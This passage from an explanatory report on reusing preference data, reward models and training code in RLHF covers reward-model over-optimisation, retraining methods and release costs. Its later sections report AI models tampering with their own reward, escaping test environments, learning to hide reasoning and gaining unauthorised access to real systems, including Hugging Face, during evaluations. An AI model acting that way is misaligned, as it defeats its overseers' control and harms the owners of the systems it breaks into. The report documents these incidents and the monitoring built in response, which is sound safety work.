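They only partly preserved that competence. Version 7 scored 92.3% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 95.1% for Meta's standard model of the same size. It scored 50.5% against 68.0% on a harder set, and 66.6% against 86.0% on one programming test. The losses might have been larger without the old data, but the report includes no run that left it out.

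### Version 12 and the limits Meta adopted

Meta tested each post-launch version for a week on randomly chosen users. It measured engagement breadth, roughly how many people used the characters on a given day, and engagement depth, how much those people used them. Seven of the eight versions improved on the one before, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Better preference data can account for only part of these gains, because versions 9 and 10 also gained the ability to send images, which increased engagement by itself.

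Version 12, which reduced usage per active user by 2.9%, was the exception. Its win rate was 70.7% on one reward-model measure, well above the usual 50–65%, but 43.7% on another. The report's text describes these as results on real users' prompts and on prompts from internal testing, but a figure caption describes two reward models, one trained on each kind of conversation.

Nie and colleagues conclude that the policy had begun producing answers that the reward model couldn't score reliably. Regular new batches of data hadn't prevented this, because a policy's answers can become very different from those in its training comparisons within a single round.

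Meta has adopted a 60% target and a 65% warning level for the win rate, and it now also treats a large gap between the two measures as a warning. The next three versions stayed within these limits, and engagement grew again. Because only one of eight releases clearly failed, the exact limits are more a sensible precaution than an established rule, and another project would need to find its own.

Every new version of a model automatically attracts reactions from users, which are a possible free source of current preference data. Meta trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up. It found that people often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where flattery was common, and seldom gave one to a useful clarifying question. Meta therefore used these predictions only to help choose example answers and relied mainly on labelers for the reward.

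### New answers with old judgements

Meta's batches suggest that comparisons should be recent, but collecting new ones requires human labellers. A cheaper alternative is to train a reward model on old comparisons, sample new answers from the current policy, and use the reward model to rank them. The answers are then on-policy, although the human judgements are old.

In theory, this need not help. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, an anonymous submission to the ICLR 2026 conference, proves that under ideal conditions DPO on stored comparisons and RLHF with a reward model have the same best policies. The proof assumes that the reward model can express exactly the same scores that DPO derives from a policy's probabilities, that both methods find the best solution, and that the policy is flexible enough to reach it. Intuitively, a reward model contains no more information about people's preferences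 than the comparisons it learned from. Sampling new answers adds no such information, but new human labels do.

The same paper's experiment gave a different result. The researchers trained Pythia, a family of small open language models, on the summarisation task from OpenAI's 2020 work. Every method used the same human comparisons and the same loss. For the on-policy version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the researchers used DPO to train the model on the best and worst. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred each model's summaries to ones written by people.

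| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on stored comparisons | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO on the model's own answers | 56.1% | 60.8% |

The two kinds of DPO took the same number of training steps, and a second pass over the stored comparisons raised the smaller model only to 52.2%. The researchers favour the explanation that a good summary is easier to recognise than to write. The reward model can use the comparisons to learn the easier task, and the policy then has to search only among answers that the reward model scores highly.

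This is also reuse across generations, because the original comparisons ranked summaries from OpenAI's models and Pythia is a different base model. The stored pairs were still useful, although the task was narrow and the models were small. The experiment didn't include new human comparisons of Pythia's own summaries, so it can't show how much they would have added.

CROCO tested a similar approach on two models, EuroLLM-9B and aya-3B. Each model wrote 64 answers to each prompt. A Skywork-Reward-V2 reward model, trained on English preferences and built on a different base model, scored them. The researchers paired the highest-scoring answer with one that scored about two standard deviations below the average, and trained with DPO. In seven languages, an AI judge preferred the trained EuroLLM's answers to the original's 53.8% to 58.4% of the time, after a correction for length. Using answers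 from other models reduced the benefit.

Zhang and colleagues also found that "online" training did no better than their "offline" method. This does not contradict the Pythia result, because the two papers use the words differently. The Pythia experiment's "online" method sampled a set of answers before training and ranked them with a reward model, much as CROCO's "offline" method did. Both papers' results favour using the model's own answers, and CROCO suggests that sampling them once can be enough.

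People did not judge the new answers in either experiment, so both depended on a reward model that could still rank them correctly. In Meta's project, a reward model that matched 72% of labelers' choices on its own batch matched only 57% on the next, when it was less than a month old. A developer can check for such a drop before training by having labelers compare about 200 pairs of the new model's answers and counting how often the old reward model matches their choices. The margin of error would be about 7 points either way, small enough to distinguish 57% from 72%.

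## Reusing a trained reward model

A developer can also reuse a reward model, either its own from its last project or one that somebody else has published. Whether this works depends largely on how strongly the new project optimises the policy to raise the reward model's score.

### Picking, filtering and reinforcement learning

Best-of-n sampling puts the least pressure on a reward model. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The policy's weights never change, so it can't learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Picking the best answer still changes what users see. The KL divergence between the picked answers and the policy's ordinary ones is

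log n − (n − 1)/n

which comes to 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000.

Developers can use the same selection to filter data for fine-tuning, as Meta did with its chat characters. The policy then picks up some of the reward model's mistakes, but staff can read the chosen answers before training starts. The optimisation pressure grows if the developer repeats this for several rounds with the same reward model.

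Reinforcement learning optimises against a reward model more strongly than other uses do. If the reward model slightly overrates some kind of answer, the policy earns more reward by producing more answers of that kind, which reinforces the shift. Training therefore tends to lead the policy towards the answers that the reward model judges least accurately.

### The proxy and the true reward

Researchers had often seen over-optimisation but seldom measured it, because measuring it takes a great many human judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human judges with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of them. They then optimised a policy for a proxy's score and tracked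 how the true reward changed.

The proxy's score kept rising, while the true reward rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas describe the true reward R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α reflects how fast the true reward rises at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. The best-of-n reward peaks at d = α/(2β), and the reinforcement learning reward at d = e^(α/β − 1). The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

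Gao and colleagues distinguish several ways a proxy can go wrong. Suppose its score is the true reward plus random noise, and both vary equally. A one-point rise in the score then brings only half a point of true reward, because the other half is noise. Such noise slows progress but can't reverse it. The researchers attribute the eventual fall in true reward mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

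Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons both gave better results. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't increase the true reward reached at a given KL divergence, though the researchers suspect that other settings could change this.

In one experiment relevant to reuse, a policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from the same proxy than one with 1.2 billion, because it was better to begin with. Its true reward peaked at almost the same divergence from its starting point, so the larger policy didn't exploit the proxy any faster. This is only mild reassurance, because the researchers tried just two sizes of GPT-3, fine-tuned on the same examples. They also warn that more capable models may one day actively manipulate a reward model.

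### How far a given set of comparisons can take a policy

A finished reward model comes with a fixed number of comparisons behind it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a developer can optimise against a reward model trained on M comparisons. In their simplified mathematical model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and any given answer is relevant to a prompt with probability p. They prove that a policy with a KL budget of K can improve on the starting policy by at most

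σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The formula suggests a KL budget of roughly log(pM). A smaller budget gives less improvement than is possible, and a larger one risks over-optimization. Because of the logarithm, extra comparisons raise the ceiling slowly. If every answer were relevant to every prompt, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 would raise it by only 11%.

Aouad and colleagues then repeated the proxy experiment with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The results closely matched the predicted dependence on the number of comparisons. The study was not about reuse, but p gives a way to think about it. If a new policy writes answers that the old comparisons provide little information about, p is in effect smaller, and the old reward model supports less optimisation than it did the first time.

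### Seventeen reward models and one policy

Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 to predict how well a reward model will work in practice. They first checked it on best-of-16 sampling. The SFT version of Tülu 3 8B generated 16 answers to each question from seven benchmarks, and each of 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the accuracy of its selections was 0.87, where 1 is a perfect correlation. A team that only needs to select answers can therefore choose a published reward model largely by its RewardBench 2 score. The researchers used a fairly weak model to generate the answers because stronger ones got so many right that the choice of reward model mattered less.

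They then used 17 reward models to train the same Tülu model with PPO. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. A version trained with DPO on the comparisons used to train most of these reward models scored 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tülu 3, trained on Tülu comparisons, some with Skywork's added | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
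| Built on Tülu 3, trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tülu 3, trained on Skywork comparisons only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Policies trained with the nine reward models in the top row did about as well as those trained with DPO, even though the reward models' test scores differed by up to 19 points. Once a reward model met a modest standard, a higher score didn't lead to a better policy. The best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.6.

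The Llama-based reward models had the highest test scores and were the best at picking answers, but worked poorly for training the policy. The one with the top test score, 72.9, raised the policy's average by only 0.4 points.

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tülu 3 8B are fine-tunes of the same base model, so this mismatch arose within one model generation. One comparison isolates it fairly well. The researchers trained three reward models on the same Tülu comparisons for one epoch at the same learning rate. Policies trained with the two reward models built on Tülu scored 59.5 and 60.3, while the policy trained with the one built on Llama Instruct scored 56.4. The Llama results stayed low with a weaker KL penalty.

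The evidence about training prompts is weaker. The PPO prompts came from the Tülu collection, which was not in the training data of the Skywork-only reward models. Policies trained with those reward models scored 57.0 and 58.5. Runs with identical settings can differ by almost a point, so 58.5 is not far below the top group.

Nobody has established why the Llama-based reward models did badly, but it may be because reward models tend to rate text from their own model family more highly. When Malik and colleagues had reward models rank answers from eight chat models, the Llama-based ones ranked Llama's answers higher than other reward models did, and the Tülu-based ones did the same for Tülu's. A Llama-based reward model might therefore shift a Tülu policy towards Llama's style, but the researchers didn't test whether this caused the poor results.

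They advise developers to train a new reward model instead of reusing a successful one. The new model would use the same comparisons and settings but start from a model closely related to the developer's own policy. This adds little compute. In their experiments, each epoch of reward model training took 64 GPU-hours, while each PPO run took 768 GPU-hours (16 GPUs for two days).

The advice is based on one policy of 8 billion parameters and one tokenizer, and other results suggest otherwise. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) used a published Llama-based reward model to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has a different base model. On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares chat answers with those of a reference model, the policy's length-corrected win rate rose from 15.5% to 22.7%. An AI judge's ratings of chat answers are a narrower measure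 than nine benchmarks, so the two findings could both be right. Using a mismatched reward model is risky, and a team with the resources to retrain one probably should.

### Retraining on fresh comparisons

The most direct way to fix an outdated reward model is to retrain it with new comparisons of the current policy's answers, as Anthropic did in its weekly rounds and Meta did for its chat characters.

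Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose a policy covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a retrained reward model for each. Every round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), so the total is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Fresh comparisons over k rounds therefore add βd log k. Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, and going from two to four adds the same amount again. The noise that α reflects does not depend on the number of rounds.

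This is a calculation, not an experiment, and it assumes that α and β don't change between rounds. It must break down when the rounds become very short. Long rounds are risky too, since version 12 of Meta's chat characters went wrong within a single round.

### Reweighting old comparisons

Some old comparisons resemble the new policy's answers more than others do. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give those comparisons more weight, which requires no new labels. Their method has four steps:

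1. Train a reward model on comparisons of the SFT model's answers, and train the policy on its scores as usual.
2. For each comparison, calculate how much more or less probable the two answers have become under the new policy.
3. Retrain the reward model, using these ratios as weights.
4. Continue training the policy with the new reward model, and measure the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the SFT model.

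The weight of a comparison is

w = [ π_new(chosen) · π_new(rejected) ] / [ π_old(chosen) · π_old(rejected) ]

These weights would give the best reward model for the current policy's answers if data were unlimited. But a few comparisons with enormous weights could dominate a limited dataset, so the researchers flatten the weights by raising them to the power 0.001. The flattening is drastic, since a pair that had become a million times as probable would count only 1.4% more than before.

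They tested the method on summarising Reddit posts, using another reward model instead of human judges. The win rate against the reference summaries, averaged over three runs of a 1-billion-parameter model, was 73.6%, up from 62.9% with PPO. On a chatbot task, the gains were only about 3 to 4 points. The next table breaks down the improvement in a single summarisation run.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
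| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, with the value model reset | 60.0% |
| PPO, with the KL penalty measured from a newer policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, reward model retrained once | 68.6% |
| Full method, reward model retrained twice | 71.7% |

Moving the starting point of the KL penalty accounts for about two-thirds of the gain and works with the old reward model unchanged. The remaining 4.2 points may come from the reweighting, but this is uncertain because the weights were nearly uniform and there was only one run. Weakening the ordinary KL penalty also helped PPO, though not as much as the full method.

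The method also requires the old policy's probability for every stored answer, so a developer has to keep the old model's weights or the probabilities. It can't use purchased comparisons whose answers came from unknown models. It seems best suited to new versions of the same model, because two generations may assign such different probabilities to the same answer that the ratios are of little use. Weighting also can't supply examples of mistakes that the old model never made.

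### Updating the reward model during training

Two newer methods update the reward model while the policy trains, without new labels from people or an outside judge. One is R2M, by Huang and colleagues. For each rollout, the reward model receives the policy's hidden states as well as the text, and a small added module combines the two. After each policy update, R2M treats the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to a prompt as a new comparison and trains the added module and the scoring layer on it. The rest of the reward model stays frozen, so the updates need little extra computation.

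The researchers tested R2M with RLOO, an algorithm that, like GRPO, compares several answers to the same prompt. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 22.9% before training, 28.4% with a frozen reward model and 34.5% with R2M. When they replaced the hidden states with random noise, the win rate was 25.4%, so the hidden states seem to carry useful information.

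Updating a reward model on its own outputs can also make the policy perform worse. On a summarisation task, updating only the scoring layer, without using the policy's hidden states, lowered the win rate from 75.3% to 66.9%, while R2M, which uses them, raised it to 81.6%. R2M's added module is trained on one policy's hidden states, so it would need retraining for use with another policy.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, present a method called SAVE, which adds a second output to an ordinary reward model to estimate the average score of the policy's answers to a prompt. SAVE treats answers that score above this average as good examples and those below it as bad ones. Early in training, the code ignores answers close to the average because their scores are weak evidence of which is better.

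SAVE raised a published 3-billion-parameter reward model's average on six benchmarks from 76.0 to 77.3. Further training on stored comparisons raised it to 76.4, and pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring answers raised it to 76.1. The differences are small, and the researchers acknowledge that studies of human preferences would be stronger evidence.

Wang and colleagues also used the improved reward model to train a new policy, starting from Qwen3-4B. Before this training, Qwen3-4B had a win rate of 50.0% on AlpacaEval 2 and 31.9% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests. Training with the original reward model raised the AlpacaEval 2 score to 51.7% but lowered the Arena-Hard score to 30.2%. Training with the improved one raised both, to 54.2% and 33.9%. A finished reward model can thus train a policy other than the one it was developed alongside, although Wang and colleagues don't seem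 to have tested a policy built on a different base model.

Neither method adds new human judgement to correct the reward model's errors. In the earlier example, the reward model gave the answer with the invented survey 2.1 and the honest answer 1.9. If the average is 2.0, SAVE would probably ignore both answers at first because they are so close to the average. Once it lowers its threshold to zero, it would train the reward model to favour the answer with the invented survey more strongly. The benchmark gains suggest that correct verdicts usually outweigh such errors, but a mistake the reward model makes consistently would probably survive and might grow.

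### Tokenizers, licences and long answers

If the reward model and the policy have different tokenizers, the code has to turn each rollout back into text, apply the reward model's chat template and tokenize it again. Malik and colleagues avoided this, but Huang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both trained Qwen policies with Llama-based reward models. The mismatch is a bigger problem for PPO than for GRPO, because PPO's value model often starts from the reward model's weights but has to make a prediction for each of the policy's own tokens.

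Licences can restrict both the reward model and the data behind it. Malik and colleagues list Tülu 3 under Meta's Llama 3.1 licence, so a reward model built on it presumably has to comply with the same terms. Retraining from the recipe may not avoid restrictions, because the judgements in the Tülu comparisons came from GPT-4o, whose outputs are subject to OpenAI's terms of use.

Long answers are also a problem. A reward model accepts only a limited amount of text, called its context length, and even an answer that fits may be much longer than anything in the model's training data. The experiments above provide little evidence about long answers because Huang and colleagues capped chat answers at 512 tokens and summaries at 50, whereas reasoning models can generate tens of thousands.

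### When the policy outgrows the reward model

A reward model can be much smaller than the policy, as it was for the largest InstructGPT model, but it has to distinguish the policy's better answers from its worse ones. This gets harder as the answers improve. In the SAVE experiments, the original reward model raised the Arena-Hard score of the weaker Qwen2.5-3B from 2.0% to 2.2% but lowered that of the stronger Qwen3-4B. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result fits the finding by Gao and colleagues that a larger policy gains less from the same reward model.

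Checking an old reward model on the new policy's answers before training will catch some of these failures, but not those that appear only once the policy has begun to optimise the score. The team therefore also needs people to compare answers from several points in the run with the starting model's answers. If the score is still rising but people have stopped preferring the newer answers, the team should go back to an earlier checkpoint.

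## How much time and money reuse saves

A developer's second RLHF run should be faster than its first, because much of the work in the first run goes into code, a labelling interface and guidelines that can be reused. The time saved depends on how long these took to build compared with the work that every run requires.

### A 30-week run and its successors

Suppose a team's first run takes 30 weeks: 16 for set-up, 6 for labelling, 3 for training and 5 for evaluation. These numbers are invented, although Lambert's example contract also allows six weeks for labelling. Set-up means writing and debugging the code, building the labelling screen, drafting the guidelines and finding a vendor. The table gives estimates in weeks, also invented, for the team's next run.

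| | Set-up | Labelling | Training | Evaluation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 16 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 30 |
| New version, set-up cut to a tenth | 1.6 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 15.6 |
| New version, labelling also halved | 1.6 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 12.6 |
| New generation, set-up cut to a quarter | 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 18 |

Reusing the set-up roughly halves the length of a run, to 15.6 weeks. Labelling and evaluation then take up 71% of the time, up from 37% in the first run, and would still take up 63% if labelling time were halved. Further work on the code would save little more time. Even with no set-up at all, the run would last 14 weeks, which is only about 2.1 times as fast as the first. To finish in six weeks, a fifth of the original time, the team would have to fit labelling, training and evaluation into 4.4 weeks.

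Reuse saves less with a new generation of models, because more of the code has to change and the old preference comparisons may not suit the new models. Similarly, Lambert reports in Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* (2024) that early attempts to move his group's PPO training from Llama 2 to other base models had been less successful.

The result depends heavily on set-up taking 16 weeks. Lambert's group had a working PPO implementation after "a few short grad student weeks", though this was one piece of code and involved no labelling operation. If set-up takes only 4 weeks, the first run lasts 18 weeks and the next takes 14.4, which saves a fifth of the time. A team that starts with good open software therefore gains less on its second run, because it was already reusing other people's work on its first.

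Halving the number of comparisons may not halve the labelling time, because booking and briefing labellers takes time however many comparisons they make. Bringing back the same labellers might save as many weeks as reusing the old comparisons.

The table also treats the stages as consecutive, but a team that receives labels in weekly batches trains on one batch while labelers work on the next. Faster training code saves no time if the team is waiting for labels.

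### Spreading the cost

If set-up costs F and each run costs another V, the average cost over n runs is

F/n + V

If F were $2 million and V were $1 million (both invented figures), one run would cost $3 million. The average cost per run would fall to $2 million for two runs, $1.5 million for four and $1.2 million for ten. Most of the saving comes in the first few runs, and the average never falls below $1 million. Maintenance, such as adapting the code to library updates, adds to V.

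Large developers may save only a small share of their costs by reusing their set-up. Suppose each run costs $20 million before set-up, about what Meta may have spent on preference data for Llama 2. Spreading the same $2 million set-up cost over ten runs lowers the average cost per run by 8%, from $22 million to $20.2 million. If nearly all of the $20 million goes on labels, reusing half the comparisons would save almost $10 million per run. Developers with the largest labelling bills therefore have the most to gain from reusing comparisons, but comparisons are also among the parts most likely to go out of date.

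Developers have to pay for computation every time they train a model. This was a small expense for InstructGPT, but Lambert wrote in 2024 that most leading developers used about half as much compute for post-training as for pretraining. He gave no source for this figure.

### From InstructGPT to GPT-4

OpenAI (2022) explained in November how it made ChatGPT. It used a model from the GPT-3.5 series, so ChatGPT counts here as a new generation. OpenAI reused InstructGPT's methods and converted the InstructGPT dataset into dialogue form. It mixed this data with new conversations in which trainers played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model.

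OpenAI describes collecting new comparisons. Staff took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random and sampled alternatives, which the trainers ranked. OpenAI repeated the process several times. It does not say how long this took, but it says the GPT-3.5 series finished training in early 2022, so the work on that base model could have taken up to most of a year.

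OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* states that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, about seven months before its release in March 2023. The company's announcement, *GPT-4*, says it spent six months "iteratively aligning" the model. OpenAI used the same RLHF process as for GPT-3.5, so it could presumably reuse much of the code.

More than 50 outside experts tested GPT-4 for dangers in fields such as cybersecurity and biology, and OpenAI used their findings to improve the model. For example, it collected extra data to teach GPT-4 to refuse requests for help making dangerous chemicals. It also added a second reward for safety, using GPT-4 itself as the classifier. OpenAI applied this reward to both acceptable and forbidden requests so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse everything. OpenAI also used more human feedback, including some from ChatGPT users.

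OpenAI doesn't say how much of the six months each task took. Most of the tasks involve collecting data or testing, which also dominate the invented example once set-up is done. But a company announcing a powerful model has good reason to emphasise its safety work, so the list may not reflect how the team spent its time.

OpenAI had also spent two years rebuilding its deep learning software and had trained GPT-3.5 as a test run for the new system. It says this work made GPT-4's main training run unusually stable, but doesn't claim that the work shortened the RLHF stage.

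### From Tülu 3 to Olmo 3

Ai2 publishes more of its work. *Tulu 3* (November 2024) covers supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and lists the models, datasets and code that Ai2 released. It also describes scaling the recipe to Llama 3.1 405B. Ai2's Open Instruct code still covered all three stages in March 2026.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) came two months later and showed that the Tülu 3 recipe also worked on a family of models that Ai2 had pretrained itself. *Olmo 3* (2025) followed in December, 11 months after the OLMo 2 paper. It has the same sequence of supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, but uses the Dolci datasets, a preference-tuning method called Delta Learning and reinforcement learning under the name OlmoRL. Ai2 also made separate Think and Instruct models and ran reinforcement learning directly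 on the base model.

Ai2 therefore kept the broad recipe for at least a year while changing much of what went into it. The intervals between papers didn't get shorter as Ai2 gained experience. The gap between the OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 papers was more than five times as long as the gap between the Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 papers. However, neither gap measures how long an RLHF run took, because Olmo 3 also involved pretraining a new base model, and work on OLMo 2 may have started long before the Tülu 3 paper appeared.

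None of these accounts compares the time a project took with the time it would have taken without reuse. To measure the saving, a developer would need to record how many weeks of work each stage took in successive runs and which parts were new. It would also need to check that the models were of similar quality, because teams can spend the time they save on improving the model. In a 2024 Interconnects post, Lambert counts six rounds of preference training for Llama 3.1, compared with five for Llama 2, so Meta's experience didn't reduce the number of rounds.

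### Other reasons for faster releases

OpenAI's releases have become more frequent. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), GPT-5.1 was out by November 2025, GPT-5.4 by March 2026 and GPT-5.5 by the end of April. Reuse may have helped, but a developer can release models more often without shortening any of its projects.

Projects can overlap. A developer that starts a 15-week run every five weeks will eventually have three runs under way at all times and release a model every five weeks, but it will probably need more staff and accelerators to support them. OpenAI was already training GPT-5.5 when it found the cause of a fault in earlier models.

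Shared code can make it easier to add staff. A member of the Llama 3 team told Lambert that the team used one simple loop of selecting good answers, SFT and DPO. Groups working on coding and mathematics could develop their data separately and feed it into this loop. A faster schedule may therefore reflect both reuse and a larger workforce, and release dates alone don't show how much each contributed.

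AI tools can also save time. In 2023, OpenAI was using GPT-4 to help people evaluate model outputs. In the later investigation, its coding agent, Codex, helped staff compare answers sampled during reinforcement learning. AI-written code could also shorten set-up, even for a team with nothing to reuse.

Another possibility is that each release changes less. Most or all of Meta's 15 versions of its chat characters were fine-tunes of one base model, so they took much less work than 15 model generations would have. OpenAI doesn't say in its post which of the GPT-5 models share a base model, and the version numbers don't show how much work went into each model.

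### What reuse can cost

The fault OpenAI was investigating was that ChatGPT mentioned goblins more and more often. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in its answers. OpenAI eventually traced this to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of answers but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or roughly 78 times as many mentions per answer as in the rest of ChatGPT's output.

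In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The habit of mentioning them also spread to answers given without that personality. OpenAI thinks later training can reinforce such a habit when developers reuse a model's answers as examples or preference data, and it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. As a stopgap, staff added an instruction to the prompt that Codex gives the model.

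Mentions of goblins are easy to search for, but a preference for long answers is harder to remove because length is sometimes useful. OpenAI partly attributed ChatGPT's wordiness to trainers who preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. The company doesn't say whether that bias came from the InstructGPT data or the new data, but a developer that reuses such judgements risks passing the preference on to its next model.

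Reusing data produced under old guidelines can cause similar problems. InstructGPT's labelers put helpfulness first when they produced training data, whereas OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to refuse inappropriate requests. Some of the converted examples may therefore have trained ChatGPT to answer requests it was meant to refuse, unless OpenAI removed them. Its post doesn't mention removing any.

Existing code can also keep a team using a weaker method. By mid-2024, TRL's DPO trainer offered seven loss functions, although Lambert thought the choice of dataset usually mattered more than the choice among them. When his group switched from DPO to its new PPO code on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, using the same data, the average benchmark score rose by 1.2 points. The gain was small for several weeks' work, though, so keeping the old code would also have been reasonable.

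Code that a team keeps extending may eventually need an overhaul. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes problems with the company's reinforcement learning environments, the tasks a model trains on, together with their tools and grading. By spring 2026 Anthropic was adding environments faster than it could check them. Some runs had also accidentally trained on a model's private reasoning, which could teach the model to hide that reasoning. Anthropic traced this to configuration errors and found other problems caused by "messy code accumulating over time".

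In April it stopped all changes to these environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. It flagged more than 10% of the environments as faulty and reinstated them only after repairs. If the team in the invented example needed a four-week overhaul after every three runs, the overhauls would add 1.3 weeks per run, nearly doubling its 1.6 weeks of set-up.

Reusing faulty environments can waste time and also teach a model to misbehave. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its restricted environment and tampered with its own reward. The test used only faulty environments, so a normal mixture with a few bad ones would probably do less harm.

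### The pauses of 2026

Security concerns can delay training even when a developer's code and data are ready. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security evaluation. OpenAI was also finding signs that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks by itself. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to secure its research systems and monitor more of its training.

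OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted its largest planned reinforcement learning run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September. The new rules also applied to existing systems, and OpenAI had to check each type of work before allowing it to resume. The company acknowledges that the changes caused substantial costs and delays to its research.

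Anthropic also paused its riskier environments for several weeks after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. During the pause, it built a program to detect models trying to escape their test environments. By 31 August it had resumed most of its reinforcement learning, but people still had to review some environments.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed reinforcement learning on its most advanced models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

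These pauses applied to reinforcement learning in general, especially with models that use tools, so an RLHF project for an ordinary chatbot might not face the same delays. In the invented example, a two-week pause would take longer than the team's entire set-up for a new version. The new safeguards also add a running cost. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computation as the sampling it monitors. If sampling makes up half of a run's computation, monitoring all of it would make the run about 10% more expensive, however much code the team had reused.
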